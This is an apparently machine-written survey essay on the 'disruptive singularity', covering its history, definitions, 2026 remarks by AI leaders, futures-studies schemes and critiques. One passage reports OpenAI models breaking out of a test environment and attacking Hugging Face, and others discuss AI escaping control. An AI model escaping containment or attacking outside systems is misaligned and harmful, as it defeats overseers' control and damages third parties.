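# The disruptive singularity: technological change too fast to manage as a catastrophic risk

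## What a singularity is, and what makes it disruptive

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technological change becomes so fast or so strange that present expectations about the future fail. Most accounts tie it to the arrival of intelligence greater than human, usually in machines. Its proponents disagree about much else, including whether it would be a moment or an era and whether it would turn out well for people.

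In a disruptive singularity, the speed of change is itself the danger. The phrase has no settled definition, but here it means a period in which technology changes faster than institutions can adapt, making catastrophe much more likely.

### Growth that reaches infinity and growth that does not

The word "singularity" comes from mathematics, where it means a point at which a formula goes to infinity and no longer gives a usable answer. SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* explains the term similarly. For example, the fraction 1/x has a singularity at x = 0. Whether a growing quantity ever reaches such a point depends on how its growth rate changes.

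Suppose a measure of technology, x, starts at 1 and grows exponentially, which means it increases at a constant percentage rate (dx/dt = kx). With k = 0.1 per year, x doubles about every seven years. It reaches roughly 2.5 in year 9 and takes 69 years to reach 1,000. It eventually exceeds any finite value, but it never becomes infinite.

Growth is hyperbolic when it is proportional to the square of the size, dx/dt = kx². The percentage growth rate is then kx, so it rises as x rises. If x starts at 1 and grows at 10 per cent a year, it will be growing at 100 per cent a year once it reaches 10. The first doubling takes five years, the second two and a half, and the third one and a quarter. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so an unlimited number of them fits within ten years.

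| Year | Exponential growth | Hyperbolic growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 9 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 10 | 2.72 | infinite |

No real stock of machines or people becomes infinite. If a hyperbolic curve fits some historical data and reaches infinity on a certain date, we should expect it to stop fitting before then, and the formula can't be used to predict what happens instead. The best-known example of such a curve is an equation for world population that Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues produced in 1960. Hyperbolic growth is also hard to tell apart from exponential growth early on. In year 3 the exponential curve is at 1.35 and the hyperbolic one is at 1.43, a gap that errors in historical data could easily hide.

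### How the word reached history and technology

In an older scientific use, the word referred to instability rather than speed. In *Determinism and Free Will*, an essay read at Cambridge in February 1873, the physicist Maxwell called a system unstable when an infinitely small difference in its present state can bring about a finite difference later. He called the places where this happens "singular points", such as a rock that frost has loosened on a mountainside, a spark that sets a forest alight, or "the little word which sets the world a fighting". Since nobody knows the present state perfectly, nobody can predict what will happen at such a point. Maxwell thought singular points were isolated and took up no appreciable part of a life, so people's conduct remains predictable in many cases.

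*John von Neumann 1903-1957*, a 1958 obituary by the mathematician Stanisław Ulam, links the idea of a singularity with technology. Von Neumann, a friend of Ulam's, had worked on quantum theory, game theory and early computing. Ulam recalled a conversation with him about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not go on as we know them.

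Much later writing relies on that one sentence, and *What is the Singularity?*, a Transpolitica book chapter on the competing definitions, prints it as von Neumann's own speech. It is Ulam's summary, and a cautious one, since Ulam wrote only that progress "gives the appearance" of approaching such a point. The phrase may also be a mathematicians' joke. In complex analysis, a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value near an essential singularity, so it has no limit there, not even infinity. Ulam did not explain whether he or von Neumann had this in mind. He did recall that his friend's guesses about the approach and course of the Second World War were mostly right, but that after the war von Neumann thought another calamity, which never came, was extremely likely and almost immediate.

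Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, made superhuman intelligence the cause of the break, whereas von Neumann's remark did not mention thinking machines. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) listed several ways such intelligence could arise: computers that "wake up", large networks that "wake up", very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. He argued that progress would be much faster once minds better than ours drove it, and that it might include building still better minds in still less time. He called this a singularity because at that point "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030, a period that has not yet ended.

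Von Neumann seemed to Vinge to be thinking of "normal progress", whereas Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. Without it, Vinge thought, the world would get merely "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". He meant this as the lesser outcome, but riches that society cannot absorb are close to what a disruptive singularity is about, and someone could worry about them while doubting that superhuman machines will ever exist.

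Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, brought the word to a mass readership in 2005. He used it for a coming period in which change is so rapid and deep that it permanently transforms human life. He predicted human-level AI by around 2029 and the merger of people with computers by around 2045. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil wrote that growth rates would be "so steep as to appear essentially vertical" but still finite, so this is not a singularity in the mathematical sense. Kurzweil (2006) explained in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* that the metaphor refers to the event horizon of a black hole, the boundary past which an outside observer can hardly see.

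Kurzweil's growth curve is exponential, so it gives a date for the singularity only once the forecaster picks a threshold. Transpolitica describes one argument that sets the threshold at the point when a computer costing about $1,000 would match all human brains combined. That gives a date of about 2045, but a different threshold would give a different year.

### Three meanings

By 2007 people were mixing these ideas together. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on AI, separated them into three schools and gave each a modest core claim and a strong claim. He favours one of the schools.

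Accelerating change is the meaning he associates with Kurzweil. Its core claim is that technological progress speeds up further progress, so the future will bring more change than people expect when they assume it will match what they have lived through. The strong claim adds that change follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, so forecasters can predict with fair precision when a given technology will arrive.

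The idea of a limit to prediction, which Yudkowsky calls the "event horizon", comes from Vinge. Humans have been the cleverest beings on the planet for a hundred thousand years, and a world in which they are not will be different in kind. The strong form of the claim, that nobody can foresee anything about that world, goes too far, because people can know something about the stakes without knowing the details. It assumes that predicting what a superior mind would do requires being as clever as it is. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the chess computer Deep Blue, whose moves you could predict only if you played at its level. Transpolitica offers the counter-example of a nuclear bomb wired to a trigger that depends on radioactive decay. Anyone can predict that the explosion will be devastating, even though no one can predict when it will happen.

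An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI improves AI and each gain makes the next one come faster. The statistician I. J. Good put forward the idea in 1965. In Yudkowsky's broader version, the loop could also run through enhanced human brains. His strong claim compares the loop to a nuclear chain reaction, which grows when each fission sets off, on average, more than one other. If each improvement in intelligence likewise triggers more than one further improvement of similar size, he argues, the process runs away and produces minds vastly more powerful than ours before physical limits stop it.

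The core claims support one another, but the strong claims conflict. For example, someone might describe the year 2099 by extending Moore's law, the long trend towards cheaper computing power, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. That forecast contradicts both the limit to prediction, which rules out such descriptions, and the intelligence explosion, in which progress after that arrival would be much faster than the old trend. Yudkowsky wrongly credited Vinge with coining the word "singularity", as Ulam's memoir shows, but this error does not affect the classification.

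Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for policymakers, concluded that all careful accounts of a singularity by the middle of this century share acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. This fits most of the literature after Vinge. It fits von Neumann less well because his remark, which Eden takes as the standard statement of discontinuity, does not mention superintelligence. Eden also describes a critic, the physicist Eric Chaisson, who accepts acceleration and superintelligence but rejects discontinuity. Chaisson argues that, on a cosmic scale, a singularity need be no more important than earlier increases in complexity.

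### What "disruptive" adds

In business, disruption usually means that a new product displaces an old one. Singularity University, which has run courses on fast-improving technologies since 2008, uses the word "singularity" in roughly the same way, according to Transpolitica. The example is digital photography, which lagged behind its enthusiasts' hopes for years, then improved quickly and replaced film. Most observers complained that nobody had warned them.

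That is painful for a film manufacturer, but the rest of society keeps functioning. Courts handle the bankruptcies, workers look for jobs in other industries, and lawmakers have years to decide whether any rules need changing. A disruptive singularity would change many fields at once, and the institutions that normally absorb the shock would fall behind too.

Eden's report comes close to the phrase "disruptive singularity" when it describes a technological singularity as "a major disruptive event" that might occur by around 2045. It does not develop "disruptive" into a concept, though, so the working definition here is not taken from the report. That definition combines two claims. The first is that technology changes faster than legislatures, regulators, courts, professional bodies and companies can adjust. The second is that this gap makes catastrophe much more likely. Either could be true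 alone. Institutions might fall far behind a technology that turns out to be harmless, and a catastrophe might come from a slow-moving technology that everyone understood.

Steady change could meet the definition if it outran slow enough institutions, so neither acceleration nor a curve that reaches infinity is required. Machines cleverer than people aren't required either, because although an intelligence explosion would be one way to bring about a disruptive singularity, several ordinary technologies advancing together might be another. Of Yudkowsky's meanings of "singularity", accelerating change is the closest, but this definition adds a claim about harm. It sets no numerical threshold for "much more likely", so different readers will choose different ones.

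A global catastrophic risk is a risk of very serious harm worldwide. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A pandemic that killed several hundred million people would be a global catastrophe, but not an existential one if the survivors rebuilt. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could overthrow might count as existential even if it killed few people.

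Vinge considered both kinds of existential outcome. He wrote that the physical extinction of humanity was one possibility but might not be the most frightening, and he asked readers to think of how people treat animals. A singularity with much less severe effects could still count as disruptive, because the working definition requires only a greater chance of catastrophe.

The broader idea of a technological singularity includes no such judgement. Kurzweil, for example, looks forward to the singularity he describes. Eden attributes much of the confusion to the use of one word for both a possible threat to human existence from superintelligent machines and a hoped-for escape from disease and ageing through the enhancement of human minds.

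### The word in 2026

In 2026 several leaders of the largest AI companies said that the singularity had begun or was close. No measurement could settle whether they are right because, as Sanders (2026) points out in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, the singularity has no agreed threshold or set date. One can still ask what each of them meant by the term.

In January, Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, said on a podcast that the singularity had arrived. According to LaPresse (2026), his reason was that AI was growing exponentially thanks to better algorithms, chips and data, which is an argument from accelerating change. He also compared the singularity to an event horizon, meaning that there is no way back, whereas Vinge's point was about prediction. In the summer, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*, he repeated the claim and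 added that AI is "already superhuman at many things". This brings him closer to Vinge, whose singularity begins with superhuman intelligence, though Vinge meant minds that surpass ours in general. Musk has a poor record of predicting dates. Electrek (2026) reports that in 2024 he predicted that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work, would arrive by 2025, and that he later moved the date to 2026.

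Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, closed a Google conference in May by saying that "we're at the foothills of the singularity". He later told Albergotti (2026), in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*, that he takes the word to mean "the era that we're in". At Stanford in June he suggested that AGI could have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution and arrive ten times faster (McDowell, 2026). These remarks describe accelerating change that is already under way. Hassabis did not claim an intelligence explosion. In Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) he describes only "soft self-improvement" so far, in which coding agents make human engineers more productive. He also admits there that his terms were "a little bit provocative" because he wanted governments and economists to start preparing, so his remark is better evidence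 of what he wants them to do than of how far the change has progressed.

It is harder to tell what Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, means by the singularity. "We are now, like, in the singularity," he said in July, and he expected it to be "hugely positive". ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) defines it as the point at which AI can improve itself, but that definition is the reporter's, and the article quotes nothing from Altman about a mechanism. An essay he wrote in 2025 is a better guide to his view. According to *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the essay described a gradual transformation in which each new ability of AI becomes routine, which again is accelerating change.

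By December, Altman was again placing the singularity in the future. "We are on the eve of the singularity," he said on a podcast released on 6 December, and this time his remarks covered all three meanings. He described AI making discoveries at an "incredible rate". He said that people have little intuition for what models much smarter than themselves could do, and he wanted a limit on how far AI outstrips people, so that "we can still understand and make good predictions about the future". He also doubted that full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better versions of itself, would go well for people. *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he called his support for a limit a regretful conclusion, because by temperament he favours going faster. Of the three men's statements, Altman's December remarks come closest to describing a disruptive singularity,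 because he treats speed as something that could take the future out of human control.

Sceptics replied that the word had lost its meaning. Marcus added in the title of *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* that nobody even knows what reaching it would mean. Brian Jackson, of the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group, did offer a test, telling Quiroz-Gutierrez that a singularity would require AI to set its own goals and sustain itself. He was discussing an incident days before Altman's July interview, in which OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Those models were pursuing a task that people had given them, he said, and OpenAI could still shut them down. His test is whether AI is independent of human control, which is not the criterion in any of Yudkowsky's three meanings.

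Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Google's chief technology officer for technology and society, came closest to the working definition, though he did not use the word "singularity" in that sentence. In a post quoted by Axios, he wrote that democracies, economies and legal systems "weren't built to absorb AI at the rate it's ...". He was describing the gap in speed. The claim that such a gap makes catastrophe more likely needs a separate argument.

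## How futures studies uses the idea, and how its critics answer

Futures studies is the academic and professional field that studies possible, probable and preferred futures. Its practitioners run workshops for governments, companies and communities, and publish in journals such as *Foresight* and the *Journal of Futures Studies*. They are mostly interested in what kind of future a singularity would be, how it compares with the alternatives and what people could do about it in advance. Few try to calculate when it might arrive. But a disruptive singularity doesn't fit easily into some of the field's best-known schemes, which either separate radical technology from catastrophe or are based on the assumption that such a break would surprise everyone.

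### Four generic futures

Jim Dator, a political scientist at the University of Hawaii, at first believed that good data and scientific models would reveal the one true future. But he kept finding forecasts that contradicted one another, each of which made sense if you accepted its premises. He began collecting images of the future from company plans, laws, politicians' statements, science fiction, opinion polls and his own students. In *Alternative Futures at the Manoa School* (2009), he sorts almost all of them into four groups.

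In the continued growth scenario, the economy keeps expanding, as modern governments officially expect. In collapse, society falls to a lower stage of development or humanity dies out, whatever the cause. In discipline, people give up on endless growth and organise their lives around shared values or the fair distribution of scarce resources. In transformation, technologies such as AI, robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology turn humanity into something "posthuman".

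Dator's bibliography lists Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* under transformation, where a singularity seems to belong. It lists Bill Joy and Martin Rees under collapse, though they also expected new technology to be extremely powerful. Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, wrote the essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in 2000, after Kurzweil's forecasts alarmed him. Rees, an astronomer, warned in *Our Final Hour* that terror, error and environmental disaster threaten humanity's future in this century. The bibliography puts John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", under continued growth for his writing on why progress is sustainable.

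Dator's description of transformation explains the split between Kurzweil and the other two. He writes that this future "anticipates and welcomes" the change in humanity, so someone who anticipates the change but dreads it doesn't fit there. A disruptive singularity combines the cause Dator associates with transformation and the result he associates with collapse. He accepts that some futures seem to overlap, but his workshops make the overlap hard to discuss, because each participant at first sees only one future. At an event in Hawaii in 2006, organisers led more than 500 people into four rooms, each fitted out as a different version of Hawaii in 2050. Everyone spent 45 minutes in each of two rooms. Under this format, nobody has to work out how the transformation in one room might lead to the collapse in the next.

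Dator also claims that all four futures "have equal probabilities of happening" in the long run and that none is good or bad in itself, but a risk analyst can't accept either claim as it stands.

If exactly one of the four had to happen, equal probabilities would give collapse a chance of one in four. But the chance of a collapse depends heavily on the period, and "the long run" has no set length. If the chance of an irreversible collapse were 0.1 per cent a year, for example, it would be about 5 per cent over 50 years, the far end of the horizon Dator normally uses, and about 63 per cent over 1,000 years. One in four would be correct only for a period of about 288 years.

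The futures can also follow one another. In an exercise that Dator wrote for the International Space University in Strasbourg, self-sufficient communities form after a brief dark age, so their world has already been through a collapse. A society might pass through all four futures in a few centuries, in which case each would have a probability close to one. Extinction is different because nothing follows it. Dator groups it with collapses that people recover from, which hides the distinction that matters most to anyone studying existential risk.

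His case for treating the futures as neutral is that people can live well in any of them and that every disaster has winners. He points out that doctors, lawyers, police officers and soldiers earn their living from other people's misfortunes, and that some people long for the simpler life that might follow an economic collapse. A depression may have winners, but extinction would leave none. Risk analysts usually multiply the probability of an event by the size of the loss, which they can't do if no future is worse than any other.

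Both claims work better as rules for running a workshop. People tend to assume that the present will continue, and Dator found that many clients refused to consider collapse at all, at least before the financial crisis of 2008. Telling them that every future is equally likely makes it harder for them to dismiss the uncomfortable ones. His instructions then ask each group how probable its future is and how close it comes to the one they would prefer, which would be pointless if he had already settled the answers.

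### A surprise that its builders expect

In futures studies, a wild card is an event that is judged unlikely but would have a very large effect. John Petersen, founder of the Arlington Institute, a think tank, developed the idea in his book *Out of the Blue*. In *Wild Cards* (2001), an article adapted from the book, he gives such events four further characteristics. They are global and directly affect the human condition, they may be disruptive for better or worse, they move fast, and no single institution, group or person can control them.

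A disruptive singularity would easily meet the first two criteria. It is less clear whether it would meet the criterion of control. A government could stop any one of the handful of companies that build the most advanced AI, but the others would probably carry on. The criterion of speed fits best. Petersen contrasts wild cards with the movement of large numbers of women into paid work in the 1950s, which was a great surprise but happened slowly enough for society to adjust. Wild cards arrive too quickly for social systems to respond effectively. This is close to the pacing problem, the tendency of law and institutions to change more slowly than the technology they govern.

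The requirement that a wild card be unlikely is hard to apply to the singularity. Petersen leaves out world wars because they are "not entirely unanticipated–at least not by the aggressor". The heads of AI companies who said in 2026 that the singularity had begun or was close are in a similar position to the aggressor, since they are spending heavily to bring about what they predict. Yet Petersen also writes that a nuclear war would certainly have counted as a wild card, although governments spent decades planning for one.

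These two examples are consistent if the test is whether somebody intends the event. An aggressor intends a world war, whereas most governments that planned for nuclear war hoped to avoid it. By that test, the arrival of very powerful AI is not a wild card, because several companies are trying to build it. A catastrophe that follows from it could still be a wild card, because those companies aren't trying to cause one. Petersen's article makes a similar distinction by listing AI among the developments that could trigger a wild card, separately from examples such as a global epidemic.

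Even the catastrophe may be too likely to qualify, because Petersen had in mind events whose chance is "very small indeed". An open letter from the Club of Rome, the think tank that commissioned *The Limits to Growth*, quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, on the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" on the scale of civilisation. His personal guess is between 10 and 25 per cent. Whether the catastrophe qualifies affects what planners do. A ministry might reasonably write a short contingency plan for contact with extraterrestrials, another item in Petersen's article, but a one-in-ten chance of global catastrophe would justify permanent staff and a budget.

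Petersen's own account of history raises a further difficulty. He believes that each era has lasted about a tenth as long as the one before, and that the next great change is due within decades. If this pattern were real, that change would be the most predictable event in his article. Whether lists of historical milestones can support such a pattern is a separate question.

### Trajectories that overlap

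In *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) consider what might become of civilisation over millions or even billions of years. They describe four broad classes of trajectory. In a status quo trajectory, civilisation stays broadly as it is. In a catastrophe trajectory, one or more events seriously harm it. In a technological transformation trajectory, a radical breakthrough changes its course, and in an astronomical trajectory it spreads beyond Earth. They connect the singularity with technological transformation, which they say could be good or bad.

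Unlike Dator's groups, these classes are meant to overlap. Baum and colleagues point out that a breakthrough could lead to catastrophe or to expansion into space, and that survivors of a catastrophe might later achieve a transformation of their own. A disruptive singularity can therefore count as both a transformation and a catastrophe, so this scheme suits it best.

The boundary with the status quo is harder to draw. If the status quo is defined as the continuation of present trends, it could include a singularity like Kurzweil's, which is reached by extending the steady doubling of computing power. Baum and colleagues avoid this result by excluding from the status quo any radical change in the state of civilisation or its underlying trends, though they admit that the boundary is a matter of interpretation. They doubt that any reasonable version of the status quo will last into the distant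 future.

In a section on technological catastrophe, they consider weapons mass-produced with nanotechnology, engineered pathogens and AI that escapes control. They expect such disasters to be more severe than natural ones, and so more likely to cause extinction or the loss of farming and industry. For a given severity, though, the aftermath should be much the same whatever the cause, so survivors who have lost agriculture would face similar problems after a volcanic eruption or a technological disaster.

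The one exception is that advanced technology could leave people alive in conditions so bad that, all else equal, they would rather be unconscious. For example, a small group might use it to enslave everyone else, or an AI built to make people happy might misunderstand what happiness is. Such a trajectory would fall below zero on a graph of total wellbeing, whereas extinction would only reach zero.

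Baum and colleagues also sketch what happens when a transformation comes late. Suppose civilisation doubles in size in each unit of time, reaching 2^t by time t, or 2^(t−n) if growth starts n units late. If growth stops or civilisation crashes on a fixed date, the delayed civilisation is smaller by a factor of 2^n. If growth instead stops at a fixed size, the delay makes no lasting difference, because both civilisations eventually reach that size. In the sketches with an end date, the speed of development doesn't change that date.

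That assumption fails in a disruptive singularity, because haste makes a crash more likely or brings it forward. If a delay of ten years postponed the crash by fifteen, civilisation would have five more years to grow before it and would end up larger than if it had hurried. Baum and colleagues don't examine how rapid technological change might overwhelm institutions. When they discuss speed, they mainly mean the speed of the catastrophe. A slow one, such as global warming, gives people more time to adapt, although the new conditions may also last longer.

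### Preparing for artificial general intelligence

The Millennium Project, an international futures organisation led by Jerome Glenn, has spent several years studying how governments should manage the transition from today's AI to AGI. The first phase of this work collected the views of 55 AI experts. In a 2023 press release, *Global cooperation urgently needed to govern risks of advanced AI*, the organisation warned that advanced systems could emerge sooner than expected and bring unprecedented risks unless governments quickly put rules in place.

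The work then grew into a book, *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence* (Glenn, 2025). *AGI Governance and the United Nations* (Glenn, 2025) reports that the book draws on 22 questions put to the 55 experts and assesses 40 possible regulations and five models of governance. The publisher's description also says that AGI could bring great advances in medicine, education and longevity if people manage it well.

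Glenn also chaired an expert panel for the Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly. Its members included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The Millennium Project's *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025) announced the panel's report, *Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence*, which came out on 28 May 2025. The report proposed a global observatory to track progress towards AGI, an international certification system, a UN framework convention and a study of whether to create a UN agency for AGI.

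The Council has less power than its name suggests, since it can advise the General Assembly but can't commit any country to anything. Its members are former presidents of the Assembly. The blog dw2 (2025), in *Governance of the transition to AGI*, compares it to Britain's House of Lords, where former members of the Commons often show more wisdom than they did in office.

The panel agreed that AGI "might well be developed within 5 Years". Slides from The Millennium Project (2025) list several reasons. Many experts predict AGI before 2030 based on scaling laws, which describe how AI models improve as developers use more computing power and data. Investment is about ten times that of the Manhattan Project, the leading laboratories have made AGI their main goal, and experts now expect it sooner than they once did.

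These reasons differ in strength. Money and ambition show that companies are trying hard, but not that they will succeed. Scaling laws predict how well a model will do on its training objective, but whether a particular score amounts to general intelligence needs a separate argument. As for the estimates, Avin (2024) warns in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, a survey of forecasting methods, that expert polls record what people think but not why, so all the answers could be wrong in the same way. Still, the panel said only that AGI might well come within five years. If negotiating a treaty takes longer than that, waiting for certainty would mean starting too late.

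In *Mini Trip Report*, Glenn (2025) describes plans to brief UN members on the recommendations in the hope of securing a General Assembly session on AGI. He again urges prompt action in *Work must begin today on forging international agreements on global governance* (Glenn, 2026). His May 2026 update to the Council, *Artificial General Intelligence* (Glenn, 2026), divides AGI into three stages. The first covers systems that equal or surpass human intelligence in diverse cognitive tasks, so governments following his scheme would have to act before anyone agreed that the process was complete.

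The UN has also set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence, separate from Glenn's. On the UN page presenting that panel's report, Secretary-General António Guterres says that "the cost of waiting is rising".

Maria Ressa, a co-chair of the panel, writes on the same United Nations page that the risks "to societies, to security, and to our species" are too high.

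### The charge of technological determinism

Some researchers think this sense of urgency is poorly founded. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed academic papers on existential risk from AI to identify their authors' assumptions. On 27 September 2024 they searched the scholarly databases Scopus and Web of Science for papers that mention AI together with existential risk, catastrophic risk or human extinction, or that discuss uncontrollable or rogue AI. They found 233 entries and removed 45 duplicates. They kept 110 papers after checking the abstracts, and 81 after reading those papers in full. At least two of the three reviewers read each of these 81 papers.

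They conclude that authors often use sudden, disruptive acceleration as "a rhetorical device". A forecast of such acceleration suggests that humanity has little time to act before a superintelligence overwhelms it, which grips readers whether or not the forecast is plausible. They add that precise probabilities have a similar effect because numbers make a guess look objective.

The most serious complaint from Bareis and colleagues is that almost none of the papers discuss the conditions AI depends on, such as chips, data centres, training data, investors and friendly governments. Most describe AI as if it grew more capable by itself. The critics call this technological determinism, the belief that technology develops by its own logic and society has to follow. One of the few exceptions they name is the philosopher David Thorstad, who argues that physical limits and scarce resources will slow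 the growth of machine intelligence.

The charge has some merit. Hassabis admitted that he chose provocative language about the singularity to make governments prepare, and companies that sell AI gain from the belief that it will soon change everything. But a frightening forecast can still be true, so a critic who wants to show that it is wrong has to examine the evidence for it as well as the way its author presents it.

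The review also can't show that researchers in general ignore chips and money. Its search terms pick out papers about extinction and catastrophe, and an economist modelling the supply of chips has little reason to mention either. Much of the relevant work appears outside journals, such as a 2021 study of whether AI could cause explosive economic growth, which the foundation Open Philanthropy published as a report. Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that their databases miss some views, and they suspect that critics of existential risk publish elsewhere. The more careful work arguing that the risk is real may also appear elsewhere. The review doesn't count how many of the 81 papers make each mistake, and its search ended before the UN panel's report and the AI progress that researchers measured in 2025 and 2026.

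Adding chips, money and politics to a forecast would not always make the projected progress slower. A shortage of chips would delay progress, but rivalry between countries might speed it up. Glenn's case already relies on the scale of investment, and his update for the Council includes a chart of spending by American technology companies.

The idea of a disruptive singularity is less open to the charge of determinism than the idea of an unstoppable superintelligence, because its working definition depends on how fast institutions can adapt. A government that hired more technical staff or slowed the release of new models could keep technological change from outpacing institutions. The definition does, however, encourage people to think of technology and institutions as separate, even though the companies that decide how fast to build are institutions too.

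### Philosophies of history

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) trace the disagreement to beliefs about how history works. They call people who expect AGI to change society profoundly "transformationalists" and their opponents "skeptics". Strong transformationalists think the change is inevitable, while weak ones think it is likely. Weak skeptics are willing to forecast the distant future but use different curves from the transformationalists, and strong skeptics think such forecasts are impossible or not worth making.

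They argue that technical knowledge alone can't settle the dispute, because the dispute depends on whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can usefully predict, and whether technological growth will speed up, stay steady or stall. They quote the influential AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who attributed the difference between optimists and pessimists to temperament and described himself as "mildly depressed".

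The history of these forecasts shows how easily one generation's assumptions pass to the next. In 1909 the American historian Henry Adams, who had extended the growth of coal output to technology and then to thought, predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. A century later the philosopher Nick Bostrom rejected Kurzweil's curves and relied on surveys of experts instead. But in one of those surveys only 31 per cent of the people approached replied, and about 68 per cent of respondents came from conferences that the survey's creators had run. If those conference respondents already believed in the singularity, Bostrom was treating the old assumption as data.

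Fisher and Severini are equally critical of sceptics who rely on curves. Theodore Modis, a long-standing critic of Kurzweil, argues that growth which looks exponential usually turns out to be the steep part of an S-curve, which later levels off. In 2005 he fitted such a curve to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72 per cent of the population. Internet use in the United States has since passed 90 per cent.

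Fisher and Severini think about future growth by comparing innovations with bottlenecks, the problems that hold up further progress. If bottlenecks multiply faster than people can solve them, technology stagnates. If the two keep pace, progress is steady, and if innovations make later ones easier quickly enough, the result is a singularity. Fisher and Severini treat which outcome to expect as largely a matter of belief. That may be right over a million years, but over five or ten, researchers can measure how much effort each advance takes and whether AI is reducing it, and the public can see when a forecast fails.

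Critics conclude that transformationalists have a heavy burden of proof, because anyone who expects AGI soon must show that machines can be intelligent, that history will keep to its long-run pattern and that exponential progress will continue. Someone worried about a disruptive singularity has to show less. A machine can help design a pathogen whether or not it counts as intelligent, and a decade of very fast change might overwhelm a regulator even if growth then levelled off. Preparing for a disaster doesn't require certainty that it will happen. Engineers, for example, build large dams to survive floods they don't expect to see in their lifetimes.

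Fisher and Severini accept that the weaker transformationalist case is not impossible, but they see a danger in the stronger one. If companies and governments believe that AGI is inevitable, each has a reason to build it first, and the race may produce the outcome they thought they were only predicting. This is an argument against calling AGI inevitable, but it is also a reason to worry about speed, since competitors who fear losing have little incentive to wait for institutions to catch up.

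### An old story in a new form

Luke Goode, a media scholar at the University of Auckland, finds in the singularity much older stories about creations that turn on their makers, going back at least to Prometheus, the Golem and the Garden of Eden. In *Life, but not as we know it*, Goode (2018) calls the singularity "as much prophecy as prediction". He sees in it the religious hope of escaping the body's limits, and describes a television documentary in which the physicist Michio Kaku told an audience that people would become "like the Gods" by merging with machines.

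Goode calls this a myth, meaning a story that helps people make sense of their lives, and he leaves open whether it is also false. Its resemblance to older prophecies is a reason for caution, because people have predicted the end of the world many times and have always been wrong. But the resemblance isn't evidence about AI itself. Plagues were real even though people explained them as divine punishment long before they knew about bacteria.

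He argues that optimists and pessimists alike present superintelligence as inevitable, and that none of the prominent people warning about AI proposed halting it. The last point no longer holds, because in 2023 the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training AI systems, as Bareis and colleagues recount. Although the proposed pause was short, calling for it implies a belief that AI development can be stopped.

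Goode's political criticism is stronger. He writes that talk of the singularity addresses people simply as humans, and so distracts them from asking which humans would benefit, who would own the technology and what power its owners would have. It also draws attention away from problems such as climate change, which Kurzweil has said there is "plenty of time" to solve. Some writers on radical technology do ask who would control it. Baum and colleagues consider what could happen if a small part of humanity used it to everyone else's detriment. But no one can answer Goode's questions from a curve of technological progress, and an account of disruption that ignored them would leave out the people whose decisions determine how fast the technology arrives.

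Avin's survey of methods suggests a way to bring those people back in. He worries that visions of paradise and extinction crowd out the outcomes in between, a problem that the biologist Drew Endy calls "the half pipe of doom". One of the methods he discusses is role-play, in which participants take opposing parts and see which strategies emerge. This work led to *Intelligence Rising*, a role-play exercise about the future of AI. Such an exercise can't show how likely a disaster is, and running a good one takes money and expertise. But its players have to decide whether to race, cooperate or slow down, so they can't treat the speed of technology as beyond their control.

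## The argument that technology outruns the ability to manage it

To conclude that a gap in speed between technology and institutions makes catastrophe more likely, someone has to accept four premises:

1. Technology that could cause a catastrophe is arriving faster than it used to.
2. Institutions can adapt only at a limited speed.
3. The resulting gap leaves dangerous capabilities without effective governance.
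4. Nothing closes the gap in time by itself.

Sociologists and lawyers wrote about slow institutions long before advanced AI existed. The claim about dangerous technology comes mostly from philosophers and, lately, governments.

### Is dangerous technology arriving faster?

This premise concerns technologies that could kill enormous numbers of people or disable the systems they depend on, so better phones and cheaper solar panels don't count. A simple count of such technologies doesn't support the premise. A German chemist discovered the nerve agents tabun and sarin in the late 1930s, several governments ran biological weapons programmes during the Second World War, and the United States tested an atomic bomb in 1945 and a hydrogen bomb in 1952. No weapon invented since then matches the hydrogen bomb for immediate destructive power.

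The premise is more plausible if it is about access to destructive technology. Only a state can build a hydrogen bomb, but a small group with the right training might be able to make a pathogen, and a cyberattack requires even less. Qing Yuan (青原, 2026), in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"), writes that in 2026 criminals used AI to automate attacks on water and power networks in several cities. Reports from one year can't establish a trend, though, and these attacks were far from a global catastrophe, so the case for the premise depends heavily on what AI will make possible next.

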